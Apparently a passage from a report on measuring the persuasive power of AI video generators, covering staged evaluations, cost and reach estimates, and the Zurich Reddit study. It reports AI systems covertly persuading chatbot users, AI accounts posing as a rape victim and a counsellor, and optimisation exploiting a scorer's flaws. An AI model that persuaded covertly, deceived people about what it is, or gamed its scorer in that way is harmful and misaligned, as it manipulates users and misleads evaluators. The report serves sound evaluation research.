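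A scorer that passes this test isn't necessarily safe to optimise against. It repeats the same mistakes, whereas the random errors in human measurements change with each sample of viewers. Suppose one clip in 1,000 contains an odd feature, perhaps a flashing caption, that raises its score by 6 points without changing its effect on people, and that scores are otherwise as accurate as the human measurements in the example above. A set of 100 clips will usually contain no flashing captions, and the top-scoring clip will have a real lead of about 1.8 points. A set of 10,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will almost certainly score highest. Its real lead will be only about 1.1 points, so the larger search selects a less persuasive clip.

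The 120 validation clips would probably not have revealed the problem, because the feature is rare in ordinary output. Researchers who train or select against a scorer should therefore test clips from the beginning, middle and end of the process on new people. If the scores keep rising while the measured effects stay flat, the scorer has stopped measuring persuasion. Retraining it on the new measurements may help, but further optimisation can exploit a different mistake, so researchers have to keep testing on people for as long as they optimise.

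## Combining the measures into one capability evaluation

A developer with a new video generator could apply these methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive and stop once the answer is clear enough. The plan below illustrates this with invented numbers. The developer wants to know whether the generator would give the flood-wall campaigners, or anyone like them, more influence than they could have without it. Before starting, the developer chooses the smallest uplift that would matter, here 1 point on a 100-point scale, and publishes the stopping rules so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

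| Stage | What the developer does | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screen | Generates 1,000 clips on five subjects, scores them and counts refusals | The generator has new abilities, or its scores differ from its predecessor's | It is a minor update that matches a predecessor already tested on people |
| Survey experiment | Compares clips with several alternatives | The uplift could be 1 point or more | The whole interval lies below 1 point |
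| Follow-up | Questions the same people four weeks later | The uplift could still be 1 point or more | The whole interval lies below 1 point, so any larger uplift was short-lived |
| Replication | Repeats the survey with new people and local clips in four countries | The average uplift could be 1 point or more, or one country's interval lies wholly above 1 | Neither is true |
| Field test | Shows clips on a harmless subject to people who agreed to take part | (last stage) | The developer has estimated how many people watch and roughly how much they change |

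The evaluation can stop after the screen only for a minor update, because researchers have not yet shown that any automated scorer predicts real persuasive effects. Evaluators use the screen mainly to find out what the generator refuses to make and to rank the clips for the survey.

In the survey experiment, six groups of 4,500 people each see a different kind of message: a placebo, a text post, one of 20 human-made films, one of 100 clips from the previous generator, one of 100 new clips chosen at random, or one of the 100 new clips with the highest automated scores. The high-scoring clips stand in for what a careful campaigner would use, so the stopping rule compares them with the films. If true effects vary by 1 point within each source and answers have an adjusted standard deviation of 15, the standard error of that uplift is

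$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{100}+\frac{1^2}{20}+\frac{2\times 15^2}{4500}} = 0.40$$

The 90 per cent interval then extends 0.66 points either way, and the evaluation stops if the measured uplift is below 0.34. If the generator has no uplift, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the evaluation stops there. The 27,000 respondents would cost $27,000 at a dollar each, far less than the films, which would cost $300,000 at Hewitt and colleagues' price of $15,000.

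If 70 per cent of respondents return for the follow-up, the interval widens to about 0.74 points either way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) dropped a planned follow-up because their main effect was small. That saved money, but they never learned how long a much larger effect in the same experiment lasted. A stopping rule should therefore cover every comparison that matters, not just the main one.

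Stopping after a survey in one country is also risky, because a generator might add little persuasive power in English but a great deal in a language with few professional film-makers. The first survey should therefore include a second country if the budget allows.

### A field test with consent

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began subtly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever a related topic such as jobs came up. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

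Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

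These figures don't carry over to generated clips, because a video campaign can buy space in a feed instead of waiting for an opportunity to persuade. But evaluators of clips should still follow Velez and colleagues' recommendation to measure both how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use and how persuasive it is when it does.

For the flood-wall generator, several thousand people could agree to use a test feed for two months, knowing that it may contain attempts to persuade them. Some would see generated clips about joining the local library, some would see human-made ones, and the rest would see neither. The developer could record how much of each clip people watch and, with permission, who joins the library. Measuring a small uplift would take far more people, but a test of this size can show how many viewers scroll past.

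### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a field test by posting AI-written comments in r/changemyview without users' consent. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a pipeline that wrote 16 replies to each post, used a language model to pick the best and posted it from an account that looked human. For some posts, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

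Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time and generic ones 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also say the researchers' ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

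The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the damage to the forum, whose members can no longer be sure they are arguing with people. Asking each participant for consent would not fully answer that objection, because the experiment also affects the moderators and other members.

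Ethics review identified the problem beforehand but didn't prevent it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions are not legally binding. The university also says the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, although the moderators report that the ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator.

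The experiment's headline figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but they did not randomly assign posts to get either an AI or a human reply. The human rate covers ordinary comments, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts and could invent a life story to suit the argument. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because those posts were later deleted. If unconvinced people were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high.

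Velez and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that such research is possible with disclosure. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not what it would be about. This may have made them more guarded. Of the people invited, 1 in 1,600 ended up in the experiment, so the result describes unusually willing people. Researchers can report these limitations so that readers can allow for them.

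### Harmless topics, debriefing and publication

Consent doesn't make every topic acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and non-profits in their tests because they considered causing participants real harm indefensible. Hackenburg and colleagues used donations to Save the Children, which involve real money and do some good.

A test on a harmless topic can overstate or understate a generator's persuasive power on more sensitive ones. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. A test about library cards may overstate how far a generator could move opinion on abortion. But it may understate the effect of a clip that stirs up hatred of a minority, since there is no equivalent way to promote a library. Testing several permissible subjects, from unfamiliar to contested,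 would at least show whether the uplift shrinks as opinions harden. King writes that DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when it involves deeply held beliefs.

Debriefing reverses some effects more reliably than others. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models raised participants' belief in conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the change. But fact-checks did not repair Nancy Pelosi's reputation after a deepfake, so the illustrative evaluation should leave real people out of its clips. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on the debriefing, but a quiz tests only understanding, so the developer should also ask the original questions again.

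Developers can safely publish most of an evaluation, including the questionnaires, comparison groups, refusal rates and results of every stage. DeepMind has released the materials needed to repeat its chat studies. Publishing the highest-scoring clips, the prompts behind them or the automated scorer is riskier, because a campaigner could use them immediately. A developer could share these privately with outside evaluators, who would otherwise have to take the results on trust.

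The dispute in the Zurich case was over whether to publish at all. The moderators argued that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage more. The university first replied that suppressing the work would be disproportionate to its importance, and the researchers later decided not to publish. By then the draft was public, and Retraction Watch kept a copy online. Withholding publication may still deter other researchers who want a journal article, but it can't remove a result that is already circulating.

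### Effect, reach and cost

Suppose the evaluation finds that generated clips raise the share of people who support the flood wall by 1 percentage point more than human-made films do. Among a million viewers, that is 10,000 extra supporters. (A rise of 1 point in the average rating would not translate so neatly, because it might move few people from opposition to support.)

Part of this effect will disappear outside the survey, and more will fade before the vote. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both losses. In their first experiment, chatbots and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive in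 a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60.

Applying the median and the same rate of fading to the flood clips gives

$$10{,}000 \times 0.14 \times \frac{5}{13} \approx 540 \text{ people}$$

With the lowest expert estimate the figure is about 40, and with the highest about 2,300.

The discount matters just as much for cost. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate, which reduced the remaining 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand showings, the video would cost $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for a chatbot. But they acknowledge that they applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median discount, the video would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. The comparison therefore depends more on a guess about attention than on the experimental results.

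The flood wall calculation depends on other assumptions. It assumes that every showing reaches a new person who can't skip the clip, but most people can scroll past a clip in a feed. It also assumes that the audience resembles the survey sample and that advertising prices stay the same, although these prices tend to rise before an election. Finally, it leaves out competing messages. If opponents of the wall use the same generator, reach as many people and persuade them equally well, the two uplifts cancel out.

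Even a generator with no uplift per view can matter if it makes the search for a better clip affordable. At a dollar per respondent, making and testing the 1,000 clips in the earlier example would cost about $226,000. The winner would be about 2.3 points better than the average clip, or less if the clips barely differ. Making 1,000 films with human producers would cost $15 million before any testing.

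### What a threshold could measure

A threshold on uplift per viewer, such as the 1 point used here, is easy to test but doesn't account for cheap production. A threshold on people persuaded per $10,000 includes production costs, but experts' estimates of the field discount differ by a factor of 60. A developer can avoid much of that uncertainty by dividing the number of people persuaded on a given budget with the generator by the number persuaded on the same budget without it, because the discount cancels out if it is the same for both. A sensible rule might require a closer look when either the uplift per viewer or this ratio is high.

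Ranking a system against people is less useful, because a percentile shows how many people the system beats but not by how much. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that its personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of the forum's users, and describes this as close to levels that experts associate with existential risk. But if 99 out of 100 users change almost nobody's mind, a system can reach the 99th percentile by persuading slightly more people than they do.

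The evaluation should compare a new generator with one already on the market and also with a baseline without generative AI, as Google DeepMind's definition of additional harm does. The first comparison shows what the new release adds, and the second shows how much gains have accumulated across releases. If each of five releases adds 0.3 points, each falls well short of a 1-point threshold, but together they add 1.5.

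Developers should also test with and without content filters, which can hide how persuasive a model is. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other models promoted them effectively. If a video generator exceeds the threshold only without its filters, the safety of the release depends on how hard the filters are to defeat, so the developer needs to test that too. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer should use the unfiltered result, because users can remove the filters.

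### Before release or after

Akbulut and colleagues argue for testing before release because they regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, and because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that point. King describes such tests as part of how DeepMind assesses its models.

Fortune reported that in April 2025 OpenAI chose to rely on terms of service and monitoring instead of testing persuasion before release, but OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation as a risk again. The Zurich researchers called on platforms to detect AI-generated manipulation and verify content. Velez and colleagues think outside audits could help, because a chatbot that covertly promotes a policy has to do so in replies that auditors can read.

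Doubts about real-world influence are another reason to monitor what happens after release. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that success in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. That conclusion is too strong, because hardly anyone has run the randomised tests that would detect such persuasion. But Simon and Tadepalli are both right that a survey can't establish reach.

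Monitoring also has gaps, particularly for video. The developer can see the request for a flood clip but loses track of the clip once the user downloads it. The platform can count views but may not know which generator made the clip, and neither can tell from its records whether the clip changed anyone's mind. If the weights are public, the developer also can't see the requests or withdraw the model after finding a problem.

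Finishing the survey stages before release therefore matters most for downloadable models. With a hosted product, a developer could reasonably run the screen and the first survey before launch and the replications and field test afterward, since it can still tighten the filters or suspend accounts.
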